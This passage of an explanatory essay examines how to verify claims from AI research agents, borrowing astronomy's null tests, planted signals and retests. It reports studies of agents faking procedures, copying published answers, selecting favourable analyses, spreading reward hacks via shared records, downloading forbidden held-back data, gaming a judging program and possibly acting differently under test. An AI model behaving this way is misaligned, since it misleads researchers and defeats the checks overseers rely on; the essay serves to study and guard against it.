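*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that searched light curves from the TESS satellite and made four claims. The system's checking program rejected two of them because the signals were not consistent across different periods of the mission. The person running the system rejected a third after looking at the individual pixels and finding that the whole field had dimmed, not just the star. The Kepler mission also produced these kinds of false alarm.

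The fourth claim passed a demanding test. Dips in two of the satellite's observing periods were used to predict when dips should appear 68 and 134 orbits later, in two periods that nobody had used to select the signal, and both appeared on time. Comparison with 400 null versions of the data put the chance of such a match at about 1 in 500. But the first report on this signal had given a reference time for the dips that was wrong by 1,000 days, an error that a separate reviewing agent noticed.

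Other astronomical results have been checked much less. The Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile mapped the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the early universe. In *Beyond AI as Assistants* (May 2026), Xu and Borrett gave the telescope's public data, but no research question, to CosmoEvolve, a system in which one agent acts as a professor and assigns work to "student" agents. The agents compared maps from different detectors and frequencies and concluded that no single limit on fine detail, or "scale cut", suits every pair of maps. The paper presents a recommended scale cut for each pair.

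Cosmologists use scale cuts to decide which data enter a measurement, so a bad cut can bias the result. Xu and Borrett call their results preliminary. They report no test on simulated maps with a known answer and no independent repeat of the analysis, and they do not say how many patterns the agents examined before choosing the ones reported. The main finding is plausible, since maps at different frequencies pick up different amounts of dust and other foreground light, but the proposed cuts still need testing.

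In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, Gebran and Bentley (2026) closely supervised agents running on xAI's Grok as they worked on a neural network that predicts a star's spectrum from its temperature, composition and other properties. One evaluation gave an average error of 0.024, but two of the agents noticed that it had scaled the data differently from the training. With matching scaling, the error was 0.0037, which Gebran and Bentley reported. The correction was sensible, but the two evaluations also used different numerical precision, and nobody established how much each change affected the error.

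The agents also flagged that the network's predictions for magnesium in cool stars did not change steadily as the amount of magnesium increased. Gebran and Bentley kept this result in the paper and said it needs to be compared with a standard physical model.

The agents caught some problems, but outsiders cannot retrace how they did it. The account of the work, published in October 2026, comes from a summary that one of the agents wrote afterwards, without the original conversations. Nobody has independently reproduced the numbers. All the test spectra were synthetic, so the network may do worse on real stars, as the lens-finding networks did on real galaxies.

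Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, the system that runs analyses for the paper-writing agent Denario, on 18 astrophysical tasks with known reference answers. Fourteen were calculations with a standard cosmology program. CMBAgent scored 0.85 out of 1 when it could consult the program's documentation and close to zero when it could not. Its main failure was code that ran without error messages but produced a plausible, wrong answer.

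The other four tasks were closer to real research. One asked for the expansion rate of the universe from a set of exploding stars. Those data cannot give the rate unless the stars' true brightness is known, so a reliable agent should say that its answer depends on an assumption. On these four tasks, CMBAgent often returned physically inconsistent results without detecting the inconsistency. The study dates from April 2026, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for comparison, so current agents may well do better.

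Errors in code can also get past automatic tests. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* reports that 47 of 65 defects deliberately planted in the pipeline's analysis tools passed the automatic checks.

### Repeating published astronomy

Another way to test agents is to have them repeat published research. For *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked with astrophysicists to turn 20 papers into 111 tasks with numerical answers, and removed those answers from the text. The best of the seven 2025 models they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 88% of the tasks but scored only 22%.

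Experts who read the logs found that agents gave up early, replaced the method with a simpler one, or skipped a step that required specialist knowledge. Some agents submitted guesses or falsely claimed to have used a procedure such as visual inspection. The experts recognised these errors, but Ye and colleagues warn that other readers might not. When the team left the published values in the papers, some agents copied them and scored 15 to 20 points higher. An agent that matches a known result may therefore have copied it without doing the analysis.

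Research by AI agents can also match a known result by luck. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents try to reproduce 14 astronomy papers. One paper measured how far a group of old stars spreads out around the centre of our galaxy. The agents recovered the main pattern but not the published size of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years).

The team found that the paper's description left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to mask the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small offset in the Gaia satellite's parallaxes, the tiny shifts in position used to measure a star's distance. These options gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. All twelve ran successfully and gave sizes from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, but only one matched the published value.

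The paper mentioned the parallax correction, 0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond, but the agents did not realise that it mattered. A star near the centre of the galaxy has a parallax of only about 0.12 thousandths of an arcsecond, so even such a small correction changes it by roughly a sixth. An experienced astronomer would probably notice this at once.

Wang and colleagues fixed the twelve analyses in advance and did not use the published value to choose among them. An agent without that restriction could try all twelve, report the one that matched that value and appear to have reproduced the paper perfectly. The problem also lies partly with the papers, because 11 of the 13 others, all from *Nature*, left at least one such choice open. The September 2026 preprint does not name the models, so it is unclear how current the result is.

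*FrontierPhysics* (November 2026) covers newer models. It examined 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra on 56 physics research tasks. In many cases the agents missed key papers or failed to use the literature to support their argument. They also lacked physical intuition, for example about which source of error was largest. Most failures did not come from wrong calculations or misunderstood physics.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found a similar gap in machine learning between doing the work and judging it. It tested agents on the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering without help, but struggled to find new ideas when the data contradicted their first ones. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting manuscripts.

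### Which errors classifiers also make

| Error | In astronomical classifiers | In AI research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or an instrumental fault taken for a signal | Kepler's false alarms near 372 days | Three of the four TESS claims |
| Unrepresentative data | Lens networks trained on simulations | Kosmos's four cell lines; a spectrum model tested only on synthetic stars |
| Invented or misattributed data | No equivalent, though wrong labels have similar effects | Undisclosed made-up datasets; numbers from the wrong experiment |
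| Analysis chosen after seeing the results | Only through the people who tune them | The best of many runs reported alone |
| Wrong explanation for a right answer | A classifier may rely on an irrelevant feature but gives no explanation | The agents in Eulig's detector test |

The first two errors are familiar, and astronomers know how to measure them. The third most clearly separates AI agents from the neural networks used to find gravitational lenses. A network can wrongly give a spiral galaxy a score of 0.99 as a lens, but it cannot replace the survey's images with others and describe the result as a search of the survey, as an agent can.

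Choosing an analysis after seeing the results is an old problem in human research. The Kepler team tuned and evaluated the Robovetter on the same null data, but they disclosed this, so others could check the effect. An agent can make many more such choices in an afternoon and may report none of them in its paper.

Classifiers are hard to compare with AI agents on wrong explanations because classifiers don't explain their results. A network that finds gravitational lenses is also right for the wrong reason if it has learned a quirk of simulated arcs, but its users know they have only a score. An agent fluently explains why its result is true, which can make people less inclined to test it.

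None of these studies gives a current error rate for agents in astronomy. The ReplicationBench scores are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no later results for several other well-known tests from 2024 and 2025, including one in which the best agent scored 21% at replicating machine-learning papers. Better models will probably make fewer technical mistakes. There is less reason to expect their reports to improve as much, since papers by 2026 agents still contained many numbers from the wrong experiment. If the obvious failures disappear first, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in papers that look sound.

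## Which astronomical checks work on an AI agent's claim

Astronomers test a candidate with null data, planted signals, lists of rival explanations, reviewers of known skill and new observations. Researchers have tried a version of each check on AI agents. The checks work best when someone can rerun the whole agent, and worst when a claim depends on events that nobody can observe again.

### Running the agent on data with nothing to find

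Researchers can run an agent with its usual instructions on null data, which contain no real effect, and count how often it reports one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated such data and asked four leading agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A p-value is the chance that noise alone would give a result at least as strong. When there is no effect, a single test chosen in advance gives a p-value of 0.05 or less 5% of the time. The agents reported p-values that low between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

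A finding from such an agent is very weak evidence. By the odds rule used for lenses, even if the agent caught every real effect, its finding would less than double the odds that the effect is real if its false-positive rate were 54%, but would multiply them by 20 if the rate were 5%.

The request for something compelling encouraged the agent to search, and an agent with a narrower question may do better. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 published datasets, which it answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns. In both sets of runs, they also made changes that should not matter, such as renaming columns or hinting at the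 answer. They counted a yes as well supported if the average answer on the real data was clearly above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those for shuffled data.

Five datasets passed both checks. Six failed at least one, but for five of those the agent's average answer was already a no. The sixth concerned student-teacher ratios. The agent leaned towards yes, with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped with those for shuffled data by 28%, above the team's limit of 20%. A dataset on mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but an overlap of 10%, so the averages alone would have been misleading. Single runs would have been more misleading still, because at least one run gave a yes for every dataset.

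When the agent found effects in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a result was did not help much. Its predictions of how often a rerun would give a higher answer correlated at only 0.34 with the actual frequency on real data, and 0.18 on shuffled data.

### Whether an agent has a false-alarm rate at all

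Kepler's Robovetter put every signal through the same tests, so its false-alarm rate on null data also applied to the real catalogue. An AI agent chooses its question and method after looking at the data, so on shuffled data it may study something else. In that case, the share of shuffled datasets in which it finds something is not the false-alarm rate of its claim about the real data. One could conclude that the claim has no false-alarm rate, because the procedure that produced it ran only once.

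Gunsilius and colleagues have a good answer, which is that an agent is a program and can run again. They draw random subsets of the data and run the agent's finished code on each, which takes little time. They sort the subsets by whether the code gives a p-value at least as low as the original or a higher one. Then they restart the agent on some subsets of each kind and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If p is the original p-value, s the share of favourable subsets on which the agent repeats its choice, and r the share of the other subsets, then:

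corrected p-value = ps / (ps + (1 − p)r)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. It repeats its choice on 60% of the favourable subsets but 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent had repeated its choice equally often on both kinds of subset, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

In simulations, this correction lowered the false-positive rate to nearly 5%. On data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. Agents also tried to correct their own p-values for the number of tests, but this failed because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

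The method assumes that the code does what the agent reports and that the agent describes its analysis accurately, an assumption the team calls "trust your agent". Many of the agents in the previous section did not meet it. The method also needs independent units, such as separate stars or patients, and does not yet cover time series or maps. It could therefore handle many star catalogues, but not the maps of the cosmic microwave background that CosmoEvolve analysed. It also does not remove an instrumental fault that affects every subset.

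An agent has a false-alarm rate for a given model, prompt and kind of data. The rate no longer applies once a person reads the results, changes the prompt and tries again, because nobody can rerun that person's choices.

An agent may also detect that it is being tested. Shuffling every column of a star catalogue would produce stars whose colours were unrelated to their temperatures. An agent that becomes more careful when data look absurd will raise fewer false alarms in the test than in normal use. Gunsilius and colleagues often saw agents react to unusual features of the data, and they avoid repeating observations within a subset partly because an agent might detect the duplicates. Testers can make null data more realistic by shuffling only the outcome column. They still cannot be sure that the agent detected nothing unusual, so a high false-alarm rate is more informative than a low one.

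### Planting effects and planting mistakes

An injection test works for an agent much as it did for Kepler. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the outcome in each dataset with an artificial one, and the other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of its variation. As the planted effect grew, the agent's answers moved towards yes in all but two datasets. In those two, the effect ran in the opposite direction to the one in the question, and the answers correctly moved towards no.

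Planted effects measure completeness only for a question fixed in advance. If an agent is told to find something interesting, there is no list of what it should have found. Completeness matters most when an agent reports finding nothing, because a null result means little if the agent misses most planted effects.

Researchers can also plant mistakes to test the checker. *DISCERN* (2026) gives eight agents datasets with planted defects and matched clean versions, which show whether an agent also flags sound data.

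In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers by planting mistakes. Their system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves every query, result and version of the code as it works. Separate "audit agents" can search this record to answer a scientist's questions. In one test, the team altered 25 of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report on variable stars, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. On a measure that penalises both missed alterations and false alarms, the best audit agent scored 0.965 out of 1 with the research record and 0.268 without it.

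The team then tested human reviewers. A language model proposed 75 misrepresentations for a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. The team removed duplicates, easy cases and those that were almost impossible to find in an hour, and had a language model write the remaining 36 into the paper. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find mistakes.

| | Paper and code only | Also the research record and audit agents |
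|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The claim that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors comes from the last row. A finding counted as valid if it matched one of the 36 planted errors. A language model did the matching five times and gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 findings. The team settled two findings by hand. The count leaves out the 39 findings that matched none of the planted errors, which may include real mistakes as well as false alarms.

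The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the group without audit agents found only one planted error. Finding two more would have cut the ratio to less than five. That group also had no access to the research record and was not allowed to use AI tools, so the study cannot separate the value of the record from the value of AI help. An ordinary coding agent might have provided much of the same benefit. Even with audit agents, the average reviewer missed about 90% of the planted errors.

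Every planted error contradicted the code or the record, so a search of the record can find that kind of mistake. A bad assumption made consistently throughout the record is harder to spot. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. An audit exposed this after the project finished, but someone still had to know that genes with similar names may be unrelated.

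### Making the agent try to refute its claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that an agent, like a planet hunter, should look for rival explanations of its own result, such as a biased sample or an arbitrary choice of method, and run the tests most likely to refute its conclusion. Scientists have often skipped such tests because they take time. If an agent can produce an analysis in almost no time, it can try to refute it just as quickly.

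In a demonstration of the danger, two AI agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, with a 95% range of 0.023 to 0.068. The second found a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase, with a range from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. The first estimate lies within the second range, so the two results do not contradict each other. The agents reached opposite conclusions because the second analysis was much less precise.

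*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also reports that instructions can change an agent's conclusion more than its numbers. When researchers told two agents to look for the analysis that best supported a hypothesis, the share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. Both changes could be due to chance, but the first agent's verdicts shifted towards the hypothesis, in one run because it stretched the threshold for significance. Writing down beforehand what counts as support would prevent this.

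Fa and Culjak did not test their proposal, but they point to a system called POPPER as evidence that it is feasible. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works. One agent designs a test for which the hypothesis predicts an effect and its negation predicts none. It sees the names of the available columns but not the data, so it cannot choose a test because the result looks good. Another agent runs the test and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts into an "e-value". In the published example the conversion is:

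e-value = 0.5 / √p

POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests. When there is no effect, each e-value averages at most 1, so the running product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. POPPER can therefore stop testing and accept the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 10, and still keep its false-positive rate to at most 10%. Stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value looks good gives no such guarantee.

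In the example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule of the immune system.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 and pathway genes are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
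| Rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value, and the published total implies that POPPER treated the missing value as 1. The final total is well above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

The guarantee holds only if every test would show no effect when the hypothesis is false. The second test does not meet this condition because ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway are both active mainly in immune cells, so they would appear in the same tissues even if neither affected the other. ZAP70 may well regulate interleukin-2, but this test is poor evidence that it does. Without this test, the total would be 5.8, and POPPER would have had to continue.

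Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate on null data, which they again made by shuffling columns. Across three sets of hypotheses, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of those with no effect in the data and correctly accepted 58% to 64% of those they treated as true. Without a step that checks whether each test is relevant, it wrongly accepted 13% to 34%. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the false acceptance rate reached 78% on one set. POPPER uses the same formula with every model, but a weak model more often supplies it with invalid tests.

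Shuffling also removes the kind of coincidence that undermines the second ZAP70 test, so the measured rates do not include errors such coincidences cause. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge a similar weakness in their test of Kosmos, because random genes do not work together the way genes in the same pathway do.

The reliability of POPPER's results still depends on what share of the hypotheses it tests are true. If one in ten is true and POPPER accepts 58% of the true ones and 8.2% of the false ones, only 44% of the hypotheses it accepts are true.

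### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Researchers can calibrate AI reviewers on cases with known answers, as Space Warps did with its volunteers. As with the volunteers, adding more reviewers helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, with correlation r, is:

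equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten judges, this gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent judges, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 4.6, and adding more would never bring the figure to five. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence did not support that conclusion.

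Choosing AI reviewers from different companies should help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer share more errors. But it also finds that more accurate models share more errors, so using better models may not make a panel more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of AI judge and finds that their errors are also correlated, even across companies.

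Agents that see each other's work can also spread bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed.

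Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the record still showed other agents how to cheat, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat there, nearly always one labeled "rejected". Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates may be very different in scientific work.

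The results are still a good reason not to count five agents with a shared record as five replications. Each agent should start from the raw data without seeing the others' work. Starting fresh seems to reduce cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that started with an empty record.

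Human reviewers also make some of the same mistakes as one another, as the lens experts probably do. An AI panel is most useful alongside a check that can fail for different reasons, such as rerunning the code or collecting new data.

### When there is no second telescope

Many fields have no check like the sharper images that settled two of the Dyson sphere cases. Economists cannot rerun a financial crisis, and astronomers cannot observe a past black-hole merger again or retake the photographic plates from the 1950s.

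Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's results in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. If "experiment" means changing something and observing the result, this rule is too strict for astronomy, because nobody can intervene on a star. Astronomers instead confirm results with an independent kind of measurement, and other observational sciences can do the same where such a measurement exists.

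Researchers can hold back part of the data. The agent explores the rest freely and then commits to one analysis, including its code. Someone else runs that code once on the held-back data. This final test has an ordinary false-positive rate, however many analyses the agent tried. The TESS agent passed a test of this kind when it successfully predicted later dips.

Holding data back makes weak signals harder to detect. A signal five times as strong as the noise in a full dataset is only about 3.5 times as strong in each half. Kepler-452b had only four dips, so holding back two would have left too few for the search to find it.

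The agent must also be unable to access the held-back data. DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data for a protein benchmark despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced the download, and Queen and colleagues restored an earlier version of the project and blocked access. They excluded Kosmos from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. Much astronomical data is public, so an agent with internet access could also download held-back survey data.

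Registering the analysis plan in advance has a similar weakness. An agent could try hundreds of analyses before its user registers the most successful one as if it were the original plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this problem in studies that use a language model as the measuring instrument. It proposes registering a plan for the next model to be released, because anyone can run an existing model before registering. Astronomers could likewise register a plan before a survey's next data release.

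Gunsilius and colleagues object that fixed plans and held-back data restrict the flexibility that makes agents useful. Their objection supports letting agents explore first, but the final test can still be set in advance.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer will check every step. If the proof passes, it is correct, regardless of which agent wrote it or how many attempts failed. The number of attempts does matter in data analysis, because if an agent tries a million analyses and reports the most significant result, that result is probably noise.

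A formally verified proof is correct even if nobody understands it, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. They may also struggle to understand a long proof. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the researcher Thang Luong warns of "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

No computer program can check in this way that a planet caused a dip in a star's light. Software can check that the code runs and that the numbers in the paper match its output. It could verify every step of the calculation that validated Kepler-452b without revealing that the list of possible explanations for the dip was incomplete.

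Google DeepMind divides research into having ideas, searching for the best candidate solution and validating it. Agents have made the first two much easier, but validation often still needs laboratories and time. In Google DeepMind's example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two drugs, and the company's agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is a favourable example from the company that makes the agent, and five drugs are too few to compare the agent with an expert. It does show that only laboratory tests could identify which suggestions were good.

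Google DeepMind recommends more public funding for experimental facilities, including automated laboratories. Such laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. Astronomers face the same limit, since an agent cannot shorten a planet's 385-day orbit. The company also wants peer reviewers to be allowed to use agents for objective tasks such as finding errors, a use that journals and funders often forbid. The DiscoveryAgent study partly supports this, provided that reviewers receive the code and the research record as well as the paper.

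Reviewers can check for many of the failures in the previous section with a complete record and some computing time. For example, they can check whether a number came from the wrong experiment, or whether an agent reported only its best run. If they remove those claims first, they will have more laboratory and telescope time for the rest.

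## A review procedure worked through with numbers

This procedure is for a team, perhaps at an archive or a journal, that receives claims from an AI agent searching a data archive. The same example illustrates all seven steps. Its agent, surveys and numbers are fictional, except where the text names a source.

In this invented example, an agent searches light curves from a space telescope for stellar properties associated with frequent flares, which are sudden brightenings. It tests 1,000 hypotheses of the form "stars with this property flare more often than similar stars without it." Twenty are true. The agent detects 80% of those, or 16, and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 980, or 49. The team sees only the resulting 65 claims. By the reliability formula, about 25% of them are true.

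Such searches are already cheap. The *Infinity Machine* agents' search of TESS data covered about 17,000 stars and cost about $58 in model fees.

### 1. Fix the claim and count every attempt

The team first writes each claim down as a single test: which stars, which property, what counts as a flare, and what result would count against the claim. It then counts everything the agent tried, including variants of the same hypothesis. If m independent variants each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

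1 − 0.95^m

This passes 50% at 14 variants. Variants run on the same data usually overlap, so reaching 50% may take more than 14, but agents can easily run more. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and choose one to report. That took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

A reader of the report can't see this selection. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs, and the agents reached opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer given a summary of each chosen analysis found no major error in 86% of them. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) adds that, by default, AI-assisted analysis leaves no auditable record of discarded attempts. The count should therefore come from an execution log that the agent cannot edit.

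The team has to choose how early to fix the analysis. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reanalysed 324 papers using a strict version of this step. One agent fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran one, and the agents that prepared the data were not allowed to test the main relationship. The strict version gives agents less flexibility, because an agent that notices something unexpected must register a new hypothesis and add it to the count. This step has gone wrong if the log contains more tests than the agent reported, or if the wording of a claim changed after the result came in.

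If a claim comes without a log, the team can have many agents analyse the same question and calculate what share of their results are at least as extreme as the claimed one. Miao and colleagues call this share the m-value. At $1.68 each, 100 runs would cost $168. A very low m-value suggests that someone selected the result, although the value depends on which analyses the agents consider reasonable.

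### 2. Run the whole agent on null data and planted effects

The agent's users may well have skipped this step. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that studies by agents often lack an explicit null comparison and present a single run as representative.

In the example, the team shuffles the flare rates among the stars, so that no property can predict them, and runs the agent again. Like Kepler's null tests, this one must cover the whole procedure. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) stress in *Phantom Evidence* that this includes the rule for selecting results. The test must also use the original prompt, because the agents that Miao and colleagues tested reached opposing conclusions that matched the beliefs in their prompts, even on shuffled data.

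On the shuffled data, the agent makes about 50 claims per 1,000 hypotheses. It made 65 on the real data, about 15 more than noise alone would produce. That excess is 23% of the claims, close to the 25% that are actually true. The team can therefore tell that most of the claims are false without knowing how many of the hypotheses are true.

Planted effects let the team estimate that number too. It adds extra flares to stars with a chosen property in 100 test cases, and the agent finds 80 of the effects. If T hypotheses are true, then:

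65 = 0.80T + 0.05(1,000 − T), which gives T = 20

The estimate is rough. Chance variation in the number of claims means that anything from almost none to nearly 40 would fit.

The team's main choice is how many null versions to run. At $1.68 per hypothesis, one pass through all 1,000 costs about $1,700, and ten null versions cost about $17,000. A small test is cheaper but may miss a serious problem. The program that judged claims for the *Infinity Machine* accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates and none of 80 fake claims. Accepting none of 80 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%, or 37 false claims per 1,000 hypotheses. The team must also choose how strong to make the planted effects, because high completeness for strong effects is little evidence of high completeness for weak ones.

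A large number of claims in the category with the most lenient rules is a warning sign. An earlier version of the *Infinity Machine* judging program limited the credit for common kinds of signal but not for single dips, and one agent submitted 240 single dips. The agent had written this plan in its notebook, so reading agents' notes is a useful check that takes little effort. If anyone changes the prompt after seeing the null results, the team has to repeat the null runs.

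### 3. Trace data and labels to their source

The team traces each number in a claim through the log to the raw measurements, and each label to whoever assigned it. For example, a claim that young stars flare more often would be circular if the catalogue listed stars as young because they flare.

A full trace can take hours per claim, so someone has to decide how far back to go. A well-organised log reduces the work. When Queen and colleagues compared audits of different systems, the auditors missed some errors even though the evidence was in the logs. One report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A trace fails if it ends at an agent's summary instead of a file, or at a file from a different run.

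The team should do the same for the data it plans to use in the retest. Any instrument, program, catalogue or set of labels shared by both datasets could produce the same false result twice. In the example, the second survey observed different stars with a different telescope and different software, so the team calls it independent and does not record that both telescopes have large pixels.

### 4. List the ordinary causes

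Someone who did not run the agent lists ordinary explanations for each claim and, for each explanation, a result that would reveal it. In the example, the list includes cosmic rays, passing asteroids, pairs of stars recorded as one, and properties known only for bright stars, whose flares are easier to see.

Nobody considers the effect of light from neighbouring stars. When pixels are large, a flare on one star also raises the brightness recorded for the star next to it. Stars in crowded parts of the sky therefore seem to flare more often, and so does any group of stars that is more common there.

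The list of causes will never be complete, so the team has to decide when to stop adding to it. Each entry takes a specialist's time, but the team can reuse the list for many claims from the same archive. If the list never rules out a claim, or contains only causes that are easy to test, the team should ask someone else to extend it.

### 5. Have reviewers grade the claims alongside rejected ones

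Reviewers grade the 65 claims without knowing where each came from. The team mixes in some hypotheses the agent rejected, 20 claims from the null data, and 20 based on planted effects. It already knows the correct answers for the last two groups.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 18 of the 20 planted effects and 6 of the 20 null claims. This reviewer is three times as likely to accept a real claim as a false one, so accepting a claim raises the odds that it is real from 16:49 to 48:49, or about even. But the test covers only false claims caused by noise, and a false claim caused by neighbouring stars may look as convincing as a real one.

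Mistakes among the rejected hypotheses are harder to find by sampling. Only 4 of the 935 are true, so a random sample of 60 has a 23% chance of including at least one. Lines and colleagues faced the same problem with rejected lenses, so they showed their random pictures to volunteers instead of showing a smaller sample to experts.

A team without thousands of volunteers can look mainly at the near misses. In their trial, Holloway and colleagues had volunteers inspect each network's top 2,000 objects, half of the next 4,000, a quarter of the next 8,000 and a random sample. The team could similarly review the 20 nearest misses, half of the next 40 and a quarter of the next 80. A real effect found in the last group then counts as four, because only a quarter of that group was reviewed. A few random picks from the rest may expose a gross error, such as a missing file that made the agent reject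 a whole class of hypotheses.

At half an hour per item, grading takes each reviewer more than 80 hours. The team must decide whether low grades eliminate claims or only move them down the queue. Here the grades only set the order, because retesting on archived data takes little enough work that the team can retest all 65 claims. A reviewer's grades are of little use if that reviewer accepts null claims about as often as planted effects.

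### 6. Test the claims on independent data

The team freezes the code for each claim and runs it once on the second survey. If the rates are the same as before, 80% of the 16 true claims and 5% of the 49 false ones pass. That leaves about 13 true claims and 2 false ones, a reliability of 84%.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derive the general rule. For a hypothesis that passes two tests out of two, it becomes:

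reliability = Rc² / (Rc² + f²)

R is the odds, before any test, that a hypothesis is true (here 20 to 980), c is the completeness, and f is the false-positive rate. The rule assumes that the tests are independent and free of bias.

Now suppose that half of the 49 false claims come from the light of neighbouring stars. The second telescope has the same weakness, so all of these claims pass again. About 13 true and 25 false claims remain, so the reliability is 34%.

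| | All false claims come from noise | Half come from neighbouring stars |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on the real data | 65 | 65 |
| Claims per null version | 50 | 25 |
| Claims that seem real after the null test | 15 | 40 |
| Claims that are real | 16 | 16 |
| Claims that pass the retest | 15 | 38 |
| Reliability after the retest | 84% | 34% |

The null data don't reveal this fault because shuffling the flare rates also breaks their link with crowding. They show only the false claims that come from noise, which are half the total, so the agent looks much better than it is. The retest seems consistent with the null data, because 38 claims pass and the team would expect about 34 based on the null data and planted effects.

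Further retests with similar telescopes would make the list less reliable, because each one loses a fifth of the real effects but none of the faulty ones. After one more retest, about 10 true and 25 false claims would remain, so 29% of the list would be true. The replication that started from VASCO's finished catalogue had a similar weakness.

The team therefore has to choose how closely the second dataset should resemble the first. A similar dataset repeats the test more exactly, while a different one shares fewer faults but may be less sensitive. Even a good retest can miss real effects, and this one misses 3 of the 16. The team should also check whether the claims that passed have something else in common, such as stars in the same part of the sky, because a high pass rate alone doesn't show that the retest worked.

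### Spending a budget of 20 follow-up observations

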